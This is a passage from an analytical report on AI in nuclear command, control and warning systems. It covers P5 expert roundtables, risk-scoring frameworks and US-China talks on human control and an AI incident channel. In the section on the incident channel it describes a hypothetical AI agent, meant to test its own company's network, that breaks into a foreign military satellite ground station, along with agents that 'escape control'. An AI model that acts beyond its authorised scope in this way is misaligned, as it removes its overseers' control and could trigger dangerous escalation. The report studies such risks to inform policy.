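Russian, British and French experts joined Chinese and American ones in a third exchange, the Normandy P5 Initiative. The P5 are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, launched the initiative in 2021 to discuss catastrophic risks. A session on AI in December 2023 went well enough that the organisers made AI in nuclear command their topic for 2024.

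The experts met online on 24 June 2024. The organisers' summary, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), is not a consensus document and does not attribute views to countries. Many participants thought the main problem was that AI would shorten the time leaders have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They also worried about corrupted data, younger staff who trust AI readings too much, and a rival that seems able to find all of a state's nuclear weapons.

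The experts were also concerned that not knowing what rivals were doing with AI was raising tensions, but governments had little incentive to publish anything in a hostile climate. They said the five governments avoided the subject for reasons including secrecy, competition, a belief that the technology was too immature to matter, and denial that it carried any risk.

The final roundtable took place in Geneva in December 2024. Two months later, the Strategic Foresight Group and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that had helped to fund the process, published proposals based on it. The institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) treats several attributes more carefully than official statements do.

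The paper points out that a country gains time to think if it analyses data faster than its rival. If both speed up, the advantage disappears, and both may have to leave more decisions to machines. Two governments would therefore get misleading results if each assessed only the speed of its own systems.

On opacity, the authors distinguish explainability from transparency. A system is explainable if its own operators can understand its output, and transparent if other countries can see how it works. They propose promoting explainability now and leaving transparency for the distant future, because governments guard their algorithms closely. This would suit Russia, which prefers to keep its rivals uncertain.

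Their treatment of tracking is weaker. They suggest that better surveillance threatens mainly China, because China relies on mobile launchers while the other four states depend more on submarines, but Russia also has mobile launchers.

They propose that a state using probabilistic AI to detect threats should check its results against a separate source of information. Backup algorithms should be trained on different data from the main ones, so that one flaw does not affect both. The launch command should have no electronic connection to the warning and decision-support systems. This would keep faulty software from launching anything by itself, though a wrong assessment could still reach a commander in a briefing. They also want the five governments to add AI terms to their shared nuclear glossary.

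In June and August 2022, the organisers consulted the disarmament ambassadors of China, France, Russia and Britain and an American representative. Strategic Foresight Group's *Consultations with P5 Disarmament Ambassadors* describes these talks as mainly about nuclear disarmament and reducing strategic risks, not AI. Political leaders and military officials also attended the last roundtable. In June 2024, the experts thought the five governments ought to be able to declare jointly that humans would remain responsible for nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that the five had still not done so.

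### From a list to a ranking

The idea that nuclear-armed states should tell each other what they fear about AI predates the October 2025 proposal. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a report for the European Leadership Network (ELN) think tank in London, recommended "fear mapping", in which the five states would identify and communicate their concerns. The P5 experts suggested a similar exchange in June 2024 and hoped it might lead to a common understanding not to use the most dangerous systems.

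Su and colleagues added an order of work, from attribute to command function to mitigation. Rand (2024) had warned in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* that overly general talk about AI might be unproductive, or even damage the existing consensus on reducing nuclear risks, and following this order guards against that.

Tracing five attributes through the six steps from sensor to launch gives 30 combinations, and diplomats would still need a way to choose which to discuss first.

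Saltini's 2023 report makes a start on ranking destabilising attributes. The US State Department funded the project, which commissioned reviews of the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature and held two workshops. At the second workshop, experts from all five countries played through two crises in which they believed an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command or was using AI-enhanced tools.

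Many participants chose traditional systems over AI for both data analysis and early warning. Faced with too much information, they preferred simpler inputs. They were also more inclined to trust AI advice that matched their existing beliefs, so a leader who favoured escalation might accept an aggressive recommendation that a more cautious one would dismiss. Younger participants seemed more willing to trust AI. Saltini gives no counts for these findings, and experts at a workshop may behave differently from officers on duty. Still, the exercises suggest that how dangerous an AI output is can depend on who receives it.

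Saltini's framework separates the risks of the technology itself from the risks that come from where a state uses it. The technological risks depend on how well people can understand the model's reasoning, how many tasks it can do, how well it performs, how it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. Reliability includes whether the model resists cyberattack, whether it confidently states false things, and whether it follows human intentions.

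The other side of the framework begins with the sensitivity of the task:

| Impact | Examples in the framework |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring the health of equipment, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, spotting preparations for a launch, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

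It then classifies the system by how much it does without supervision. Light automation covers a single task. A semi-autonomous system leaves crucial decisions to people, while a fully autonomous one can decide and act on its own.

Saltini writes that these categories could be developed into a scoring system, but somebody would have to decide how to weigh them. Performance would be hard to score. Saltini associates it with greater risk, because more powerful models bring new dangers and people understand them less well, but a model that performs better also makes fewer mistakes at its task. If negotiators simply added risk points for higher performance, they would reward a state for installing a worse model.

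A rating would also go out of date. More capable models have long since replaced those of 2023, so two states that agreed on a score would have to agree on a new one whenever either updated its software.

### Where to draw the line

Saltini proposed that the five states use the framework to agree on a moratorium. They would keep the riskiest models, including large language models, out of the most sensitive parts of nuclear command until the models were entirely interpretable and the technological risks were solved. If these conditions were applied literally, the moratorium might never end, because researchers may never be able to explain every output of a large model. A government that thought AI would help it detect false alarms would be reluctant to accept such an open-ended moratorium.

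Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre starts from this reluctance. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and argues that China and the United States should also consider the benefits of using AI there. Sun proposes that they divide nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps, look for the risks at each step, and identify red lines that both can accept. Sun would rather deepen the existing agreement on human control than rush into substantive military talks, and suggests that experts could meanwhile discuss whether to extend that agreement to other strategic weapons.

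Drawing red lines resembles the method of Su and colleagues, but it ends in a prohibition rather than a mitigation. It is also compatible with a narrower version of the moratorium, which never covered simple software or low-impact tasks. The practical difference is that a red line needs no scores, so two governments can agree that no machine may order a launch even if they haven't decided exactly how dangerous such a machine would be. But they will probably find few such lines, and those may forbid only what neither government wanted to do.

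Saltini (2025) put more weight on thresholds in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a brief prepared for a European Union seminar. The brief names four attributes that make advanced AI unsuitable for nuclear decisions: unreliability, opacity, vulnerability to cyberattack, and misalignment (model behaviour that departs from what people want). Whether a use is acceptable depends on these attributes, the system's role, and how much human control and backup surrounds it. The critical threshold is that an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences.

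For example, Saltini considers an image-recognition model a high risk if it is opaque, prone to detecting objects that are not there, and the only source of warning. A state could benefit from the model if it had largely fixed the errors and security flaws and used it alongside another system. The risk depends as much on how the model is used as on the model itself, so a state could move a system below the threshold without changing the software much.

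The word "never" needs interpretation, though. Suppose a model gives a seriously misleading assessment in one alarm out of 1,000, and a separate check misses one such error in 100. If the two fail independently, a wrong assessment still gets through in one alarm out of 100,000. States could instead agree on a maximum failure rate, which they would struggle to test without real attacks, or on a design rule that no single AI failure may be enough to cause a launch. The design rule is easier to apply, since an engineer can look for a second safeguard without knowing exactly how often the first one fails.

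Thresholds based on failure do not cover AI that tracks submarines, because this AI is most threatening when it works. For such cases, Su and colleagues suggest limits on behaviour modelled on two agreements between the Soviet Union and the United States, neither of which reduced the number of weapons. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea set rules for ships and aircraft that met on or over the high seas, and the 1989 agreement covered dangerous military activities.

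Su and colleagues give examples of activities that new rules might address, including an Australian, British and American test of AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines, and a Chinese radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors, that took images of a US Navy base in Norfolk, Virginia. Rules of behaviour would be easier to write for satellites than for the sea, because two navies could agree to keep underwater drones away from missile submarines, but neither could tell the other where its submarines were.

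### A worked example

The following case and its numbers are illustrative. State A installs a large language model in its warning centre. When a satellite or radar detects something unusual, the model summarises all the incoming reports in half a page for the commander on duty. It makes no recommendations and controls no weapons. State B, a rival, learns that the model exists and wants to know how worried to be.

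The ELN framework has no numerical scale, so suppose the two states rate technology from 1 to 4, task sensitivity from 1 to 4, and autonomy from 1 to 3, and multiply the ratings. Suppose they also agree to a moratorium on anything scoring 12 or more.

| Question | State A's rating | State B's rating | What A would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| How risky is the technology? | 3: capable but opaque | 3: capable but opaque | The type of model, and how often it omitted or invented facts in tests |
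| How sensitive is the task? | 2: it analyses sensor data | 3: it shapes the advice the leader receives | Who reads the summary and what they do with it |
| How much does it do unsupervised? | 1: it only writes summaries | 2: officers have no time to check it | Whether officers also see the original reports, and how long they have |
| Score | 6 | 18 | |

A thinks its system is well below the limit, and B thinks it is well above. They agree about the model but disagree about the command centre around it. The framework lists sensor analysis as moderate and suggesting courses of action as high, and a summary of an apparent attack falls somewhere in between. The autonomy rating depends on whether the commander reads the original reports, which B can't observe.

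B would also have to disclose information to explain its score. It may have rated the system harshly because it believes A plans to launch on warning and allows only eight minutes for assessment, in which case its explanation would reveal what it thinks it knows about A's war plans. B might also have to admit that its own officers rarely check summaries when they are in a hurry. If B later bought similar software, the ratings would probably reverse, because B would know its own safeguards and A would not. Each state would then need the same kind of information from the other, which might make a trade easier.

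The formula also produces odd results. A simple rule-based machine that retaliates automatically would rate 1 for technology, 4 for sensitivity and 3 for autonomy, giving it a score of 12, lower than B's score for a program that writes summaries. If the states added the ratings instead, the two systems would tie at 8. Neither result is sensible, so negotiators would probably need to prohibit automatic retaliation separately, whatever its score.

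Su and colleagues propose a sequence with a different starting point. Suppose the two states choose opacity as the attribute. Opacity has no effect on sensing, because the model does not operate the sensors, but it matters a great deal in the assessment. For example, a satellite reports five launches, and a ground station passes on the same satellite's data in a different format. The model mistakes these for separate observations and writes that two sources have detected an attack. The commander cannot see how the model counted two sources.

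In the invented peacetime figures used earlier, an alarm from one sensor had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, and confirmation from an independent sensor raised this to about 1 in 11. The commander would act as though the chance were about 1 in 11 when the evidence supported only about 1 in 10,000. At the advice stage, the commander tells the leader that two sources agree, without mentioning the model.

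Each step calls for a different mitigation. For assessment, ordinary rule-based software could count the sensors, and every sentence of the summary could link to its source report. The commander could also have a separate display that doesn't depend on the model. For advice, rules could require the commander to name the sensors and say that AI wrote the summary, much as Shanahan, the retired general, wants analysts to do. State A could adopt these measures for its own protection and describe them to B in a few sentences, without handing over the model.

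Officials can learn what to change by tracing the attribute in this way, but not from the score. However, tracing does not establish whether this danger deserves attention before others, such as poisoned training data or a faster missile-tracking system. The two methods are more useful together, because officials can use a rough rating to choose which systems to discuss and then use the sequence to examine each one.

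Saltini's threshold would depend on whether anything else would stop the error if the model reported an attack that wasn't happening. State A would point to the separate display, and State B would ask whether anyone looks at it. The states would still need much the same disclosures, but they could skip the argument about numbers.

They might also follow Sun's approach and agree on a red line, for example that no commander may report an attack based only on an AI summary. Both could accept this rule without agreeing on a score, and A would have to disclose very little to make the promise. The summary could still influence what the commander looks for in the original reports. A commander who has just read that two sources confirm an attack may check the radar data mainly for signs of the missiles.

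## Official talks between the United States and China

Experts can analyse how an opaque model might mislead a commander, but only governments can change how command centres work. Among rival nuclear-armed states, only the United States and China have publicly opened official talks specifically about AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026, and their leaders discussed AI at five summits.

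| Meeting | Who led it | Property of AI named in public |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Biden and Xi | None |
| Geneva, May 2024 | American national security and State Department officials; Chinese foreign ministry | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | None directly, though human control of nuclear use implies a limit on autonomy |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | None |
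| New York, September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng | Escaping human control |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | None directly, though China called for human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Autonomy, according to Bessent |

US and Chinese officials have not publicly named speed, opaque models or the tracking of hidden missiles as a shared concern, though they may have raised them in private.

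### Woodside and Geneva

When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. That subject was broad enough to include anything from chatbots to missile guidance. Newspapers had reported beforehand that the two might also rule out AI in nuclear command, but the leaders announced no such pledge.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. According to participants, the Chinese side brought up American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. In their public accounts of the meeting, China also objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, and the United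 States complained about Chinese misuse of AI.

Beijing had reason to bring up restrictions on chip sales, since a government that can't buy the best hardware may suspect that talks on AI safety are another way to hold it back. But the delegations had only a day, and discussing the restrictions left less time for what an AI system might do in a warning centre. They held no second round while Biden was in office.

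American and Chinese arms control officials had also met in November 2023, for the first time in almost five years. China suspended those talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Both sets of talks had stalled by that summer, and the two countries' leaders took the next step.

### The nuclear pledge in Lima

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this wording from the White House's account. The official Chinese summary echoed the commitment. Because each government recorded the commitment separately, neither can easily claim later that the other invented it.

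In their accounts, neither government named a property of AI, explained what counts as control, or extended the pledge to the warnings and advice that come before a decision. The White House's sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, and only the surrounding passage connects the two. The White House added that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase that contains no requirement an engineer could check.

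Still, the pledge was an advance, because China had not joined the United States, Britain and France when they made a similar promise in 2022. Biden and Xi also chose a promise that required no disclosure from either military. A government can say that a person will decide on nuclear use without revealing which software that person relies on. This also limits the pledge's value, since a rival learns nothing about the software.

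### A restart through the trade teams

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said afterwards the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo spoke of promoting AI and improving its governance but named no particular danger.

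According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, diplomats and science officials handled the Geneva round, but trade negotiators were now coordinating the talks on AI because the trade teams met often and already had a working relationship. The analysis predicted that the talks would lean towards trade, including export controls and the governance of AI models.

By July the two governments were planning to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The meeting would be their first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). It would come 28 months after the Geneva talks, a period in which developers replaced the leading models several times.

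Bessent and He Lifeng met on 20 September at the New York offices of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal, and that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the New York talks. That subject had taken over the talks in Geneva.

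Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the New York session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, and promised to follow it up through the same mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The session was part of the eighth round of those consultations, which also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment.

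Bessent told reporters that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. He was talking about what the two governments know of each other's AI, which is different from opacity as an attribute of the AI itself. A model that its own operators can't explain would be just as opaque after the governments had told each other about it. The experts from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states had separated these two meanings, and officials would need to do the same before they could put opacity on an agenda.

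### Two texts from Washington

Xi's visit ended on 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that day in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had closed without a formal agreement on AI. Within hours, each government had published its own list of outcomes. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both lists, which match closely on the central points: the two countries would have a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold another exchange in the autumn, and set up a communication channel for incidents.

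The two governments described the talks slightly differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials have continued to write "AI".

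The wording may never matter, because the White House treats the two terms as synonyms. But many people use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. If the countries later agreed to limit "SI" in warning systems, a defence ministry could argue that a ten-year-old program for recognising rocket plumes was exempt because it was not superintelligence. The program might still be opaque and raise false alarms. Defining the term in the agreement would prevent that argument.

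China's separate account of the leaders' meeting was broader. Lonergan quotes it as calling on the two countries to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and affirming that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan sees the second phrase as an echo of the Lima pledge. It covers far more systems than that pledge did but is much vaguer, because human control requires something quite different for a hospital's scheduling software than for a nuclear launch.

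At the September meeting, Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His reluctance helps explain why the first practical measure was a means of communication, under which each government is meant to tell the other when something goes wrong but remains free to build what it likes.

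### How the incident channel would work

Bessent thinks either country should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that the channel for these warnings was aimed at major dangers such as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that escape control. The sender would in effect admit a problem so that the other government did not mistake a malfunction for an attack.

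Suppose an American company's AI agent, supposed to test the company's own network, breaks into the ground station of a Chinese operator whose satellites carry military communications. Chinese engineers notice the intrusion within minutes but can't tell whether a company, a criminal group or the US military is behind it. A prompt explanation from Washington could stop a Chinese commander from treating the intrusion as preparation for a strike.

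The warning would have to go through four handovers. The company that discovered the intrusion would have to tell a government agency, which would have to find an official with authority to contact Beijing. That official would have to reach a Chinese officer, who would then have to reach the military. If each handover took 30 minutes, the warning would arrive two hours after the company discovered the intrusion. That is about four times as long as an intercontinental missile's flight, so the channel would be of little use once an early-warning system had reported a launch. It could be more useful in a crisis that builds over several days, when an unexplained intrusion adds to existing suspicion.

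By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Staffing affects both speed and trust. A finance ministry may have good access to the leader but no one on duty overnight who understands satellite networks. A military operations centre is staffed all night, but the other government could suspect that its message was part of a deception.

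The threshold for an alert is just as important. Suppose developers in one country record 2,000 cases a year in which a model does something unauthorised outside its test environment. In 40 of those cases the model reaches a computer in the other country, and in four it reaches a government or military network. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the definition:

| What triggers an alert | Alerts a year | Average interval |
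|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised action | 2,000 | About four hours |
| Reaching a computer in the other country | 40 | About nine days |
| Reaching a government or military network | 4 | About three months |

Officers who received an alert every four hours would soon stop reading them closely. If they received four a year, they would take each one seriously but get little practice in responding. The strictest threshold also requires the sender to know what the model has reached, which may be the last thing investigators find out. The middle threshold looks the most workable in this example, because it would produce enough alerts to keep officers in practice and does not depend on identifying the victim.

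In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed the questions it thought the November exchange should settle. It wanted the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side failed to report. The list is not an official agenda, but a person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been short in September and that both sides planned to take up specifics in November.

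The last of those questions is the hardest. A penalty for failing to report works only if the other government can detect what went unreported. Penalties might also make officials more cautious about what they admit. The channel would probably work better if an honest warning benefited the sender, for example through an understanding that the recipient would ask questions before retaliating. Neither government has promised any such benefit.

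It is also unclear whether a failure inside nuclear command would count as an AI incident. If a Chinese warning system mistook an American space launch for an attack, and officers caught the error, the American government would want to know, but reporting it would reveal a weakness in one of China's most secret systems. Officials have described the channel in terms of models that escape control, and a warning system can raise a false alarm without escaping control. The governments could exclude such failures, without saying so, by adopting a definition written for models that escape control.

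A second channel may be better suited to military emergencies. In September the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis prevention and on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's one-page summary gave few details and treated the memorandum separately from the AI channel. In the example of the satellite intrusion, Washington would have to decide whether to use one channel or both. If the Treasury reported a runaway agent while the Pentagon was still saying it knew nothing, Chinese officers would have reason to doubt both messages.

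Carla Freeman objects that Chinese officials tend not to answer until the leadership has decided on a response. Her objection applies to either channel. Kelly and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Regular exchanges about minor incidents could help build that habit, because duty officers would already have permission to send routine messages and would know who would receive them.

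### The Shenzhen understanding

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared dangers and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". In the remarks that The Straits Times reported, he did not mention nuclear weapons or military use.

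The military element emerged the day after the summit, when Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the same interview, which AsiaOne reported, he described the understanding in two other ways: that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

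These three versions would have different effects. For years, both navies have used defensive guns on ships that detect an incoming missile and fire automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. These guns would break a rule that people must take part in any military decision that software makes, but a rule covering only major actions would probably allow them. The version about launching an operation is looser still. It would let a general order an offensive and then leave autonomous drones to choose targets for the rest of the week, because a human would have been involved in the launch.

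Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", and neither government has published a definition. "Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the likely deaths, the target or the risk of escalation. Firing a single cruise missile is a small action by the first measure, but if the missile hits a rival's nuclear command bunker, it is among the most dangerous conventional attacks a state could make. For nuclear deterrence, a definition based on the target would be far more useful than one based on the size of the attack.

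"Involved" is a lower standard than "control", the word Biden and Xi used in 2024. A technician who switches a system on is involved, and so is an officer who sees the result on a screen. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, therefore requires less than the Lima pledge, though it covers many more weapons. The next table applies both to examples from earlier in this report.

| Example | Lima pledge, 2024 | Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it |
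|---|---|---|
| Launching a nuclear missile | A human must control the decision | A human must be involved |
| An AI summary tells a leader that an attack is under way | Not covered | Unclear, because a summary is neither a decision nor an action |
| A conventional strike on mobile missile launchers | Not covered | A human must be involved, if the strike counts as major |
| An agent attacks a warning satellite through its software | Not covered | Unclear, because the governments have not said whether this is a military action |
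| Software tracks missile submarines | Not covered | Probably not covered until someone acts on the result |

The third row is the most valuable addition because it covers conventional attacks on a state's missiles, which could start a nuclear war by accident and which the Lima pledge did not address. The new rule would require only that a person take part in such a strike, and would not stop a person from ordering one.

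A Chinese account of the understanding would help establish whether it can be treated as an agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent said, but Xinhua did not mention military decisions and presented the remark as Xi's view of what the countries should do. The agreement it reported was to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. A longer account from Xinhua's Korean-language service reported that Trump named SI, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation, but it also did not mention the use of SI in war.

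The missing confirmation has several possible explanations. Xi may have accepted the point in conversation but not wanted to publicise a promise that would bind the Chinese armed forces. Chinese officials may think that "always under human control" already includes military systems. Or Bessent, who was presenting the trip's achievements on television, may have made a general exchange sound firmer than it was. The two governments have not published a joint text on military AI that would settle the matter. For now, Shenzhen is best described as an American account of an understanding, while both governments publicly support the Lima pledge.

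AsiaOne's report mentions "other safeguards" besides human involvement but does not identify any. Bessent insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

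### Whether the November exchange took place

Both governments had promised to hold another session of the dialogue in November. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" it, which could mean a separate meeting of officials or a few minutes of the leaders' conversation. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri still wrote in an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next session was set for that month. By early December there was no public report of a separate session, although officials could have met without announcing it.

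Leaders can endorse a principle in ten minutes, but officials need much longer to agree on which incidents to report or what "involved" means. If the exchange consisted only of the leaders' discussion, the dialogue has had one working session, held in New York as part of a trade negotiation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to deal with tariffs.

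On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo replied that China was willing to continue it but saw the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Finance officials and nuclear questions

Since 2023, arms control specialists have met on this subject in Washington, technology and foreign policy officials in Geneva, and finance and trade officials in New York. The finance and trade officials have met most often and probably have the best access to the leaders. Bessent and He Lifeng could put a proposal to Trump and Xi within a week, as they did with the incident channel. The Geneva delegations announced no agreement in 2024.

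But finance officials are poorly placed to discuss destabilising attributes. Judging whether an opaque warning system is dangerous requires knowing how many minutes the officers have, what other sensors they can consult, and what the leader sees. Neither a treasury nor a commerce ministry has this information, and a general would be unlikely to share it with them. Their staff do know some relevant things, such as how companies test models and who can buy which chips. These limits on what they know may partly explain why the New York talks produced a plan for runaway agents and nothing about early warning.

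Putting AI among trade issues also creates a risk that negotiators will exchange concessions on one issue for concessions on another. A negotiator could offer progress on the incident channel in return for lower tariffs, or delay it because of a dispute about chips. The Americans kept export controls out of the September talks, but some of the people who might discuss AI safety in the next round also negotiate about chips, and others are close to those who do. The November restrictions gave China a new reason to bring up export controls.

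Putting trade officials in charge is not a permanent choice. They could also keep overall responsibility and refer the nuclear questions to people who understand them. Technical or military advisers may have been present in New York, since the governments have not published full lists of attendees. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and military dialogue suggested an effort to make stability more durable.

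### What the talks should cover

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, favours working-level talks on nuclear issues. The participants would be officials who know the subject and can stay with it for years. They could follow the sequence that the SIPRI researchers proposed and trace how an attribute such as opacity affects warning, advice and decisions. This format would address the attributes of nuclear systems more directly than any other.

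The main objection is political. China has already suspended arms control talks once over Taiwan, and it could do so again, leaving even well-chosen officials with nobody to talk to. Chinese officials have also long argued that the United States should cut its much larger arsenal before expecting China to be open about its own.

MacCarthy and Schonander of Brookings recommend a modest technical exchange. This fits Bessent's stated aims better than any other proposal, since he expects the two sides to compare how they test models before release. Writing in Caixin, Abiri similarly proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Specialists might compare how they measure a model's tendency to take unauthorised actions, or how often it gives a confident wrong answer. Both properties would also matter in a command centre.

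A technical exchange is easier to begin because neither side has to discuss its nuclear forces, but the governments may learn little about military models from results for commercial ones. A chatbot that passes a safety test in an office could still mislead an officer who has only eight minutes and jammed radar data to work with. Still, if specialists agreed on how to measure a civilian model's reliability, the two governments would have a common vocabulary, which they now lack, for asking about military models later.

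Lonergan would judge the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. Such steps might lower the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. She points out that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI development or alter the balance of power, and that they have no means of verification or enforcement, so they will disappoint anyone who expects arms control.

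Lonergan notes that each country sees AI as both a source of military advantage and a danger, particularly where it might influence decisions on nuclear weapons. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage global stability. It also worries that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, a concern the United States does not share. The two governments can therefore want a hotline for partly different reasons, and may disagree about what to report on it. For example, China could regard a model that spreads political rumours as a serious incident, while the United States could see it as a matter of free speech.

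These positions differ mostly over where to begin. CNAS would start where the consequences of a mistake are worst, and MacCarthy and Schonander where agreement is most likely. Lonergan's standard is compatible with either. The definition of a serious incident looks like the best first item, because both governments have already agreed to build a channel that can't function without that definition. Officials could ask whether it should include errors in systems that support nuclear warning. Even a refusal would show each side where the other wants the limit. If they agreed to include such errors, they would need to bring in people who know how those systems work.

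### Other pairs of rivals

The United States and Russia have no publicly known official channel on AI and nuclear weapons. They came closest in 2021, when they set up a working group on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a title broad enough to include AI. The United States suspended those talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The two countries still have centres that can exchange notices about events such as missile tests, and they could add notices about AI without building anything new. Agreeing on the wording would be difficult because Russia dislikes terms such as "reliability" and "explainability" in international agreements.

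India and Pakistan have several agreements to reduce nuclear risks, but none deals with AI. They exchange lists of nuclear facilities every January, and since 2005 they have promised to give notice of ballistic missile tests, though not tests of cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. Under a 2007 agreement, each is supposed to tell the other about any accident involving nuclear weapons that could cause fallout or lead to war. The agreement probably would not cover a false alarm from an AI warning system, because nothing would have happened to a weapon. The two countries' military operations chiefs also have a hotline, which they used to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025. The two countries could extend the 2007 agreement to serious warning errors, but missile flight times are about five minutes, so a notice would mostly help to explain an alarm that had already passed.

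## Multilateral forums, from the five nuclear-weapon states to the United Nations

Russia, India and Pakistan have no publicly known official talks with their rivals on AI and nuclear weapons, but all three have taken positions on the subject in larger forums. Many of these forums include countries without nuclear weapons. Governments in these forums have written mostly about human control and only occasionally about properties of AI.

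| Forum or text | What it contains on nuclear decisions | Property of AI named in that connection | Nuclear-armed states outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper by France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | A promise of human control | None | The other six |
| P5 process | No public text on AI | None in public | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Dialogue between China, Russia and the United States, announced November 2026 | No public text on AI | None in public | The other six |
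| NPT Review Conference, 2026 | Human control in early drafts only | AI in general, in one draft | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Stockholm Initiative paper, 2025 | Risks of AI near nuclear weapons | Bias, design flaws | All nine |
| Blueprint from the Seoul summit on military AI, 2024 | Human control, in the words of the 2022 paper | None in that sentence | Several, including China, India and Russia |

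India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Forums based on the treaty therefore leave out four of the nine nuclear-armed states, including India and Pakistan, the rivals with the shortest missile flight times between them.

### A promise by three governments

The oldest of these texts is *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted three days before an NPT review conference opened in New York. In it they promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". They described this as consistent with long-standing policy.

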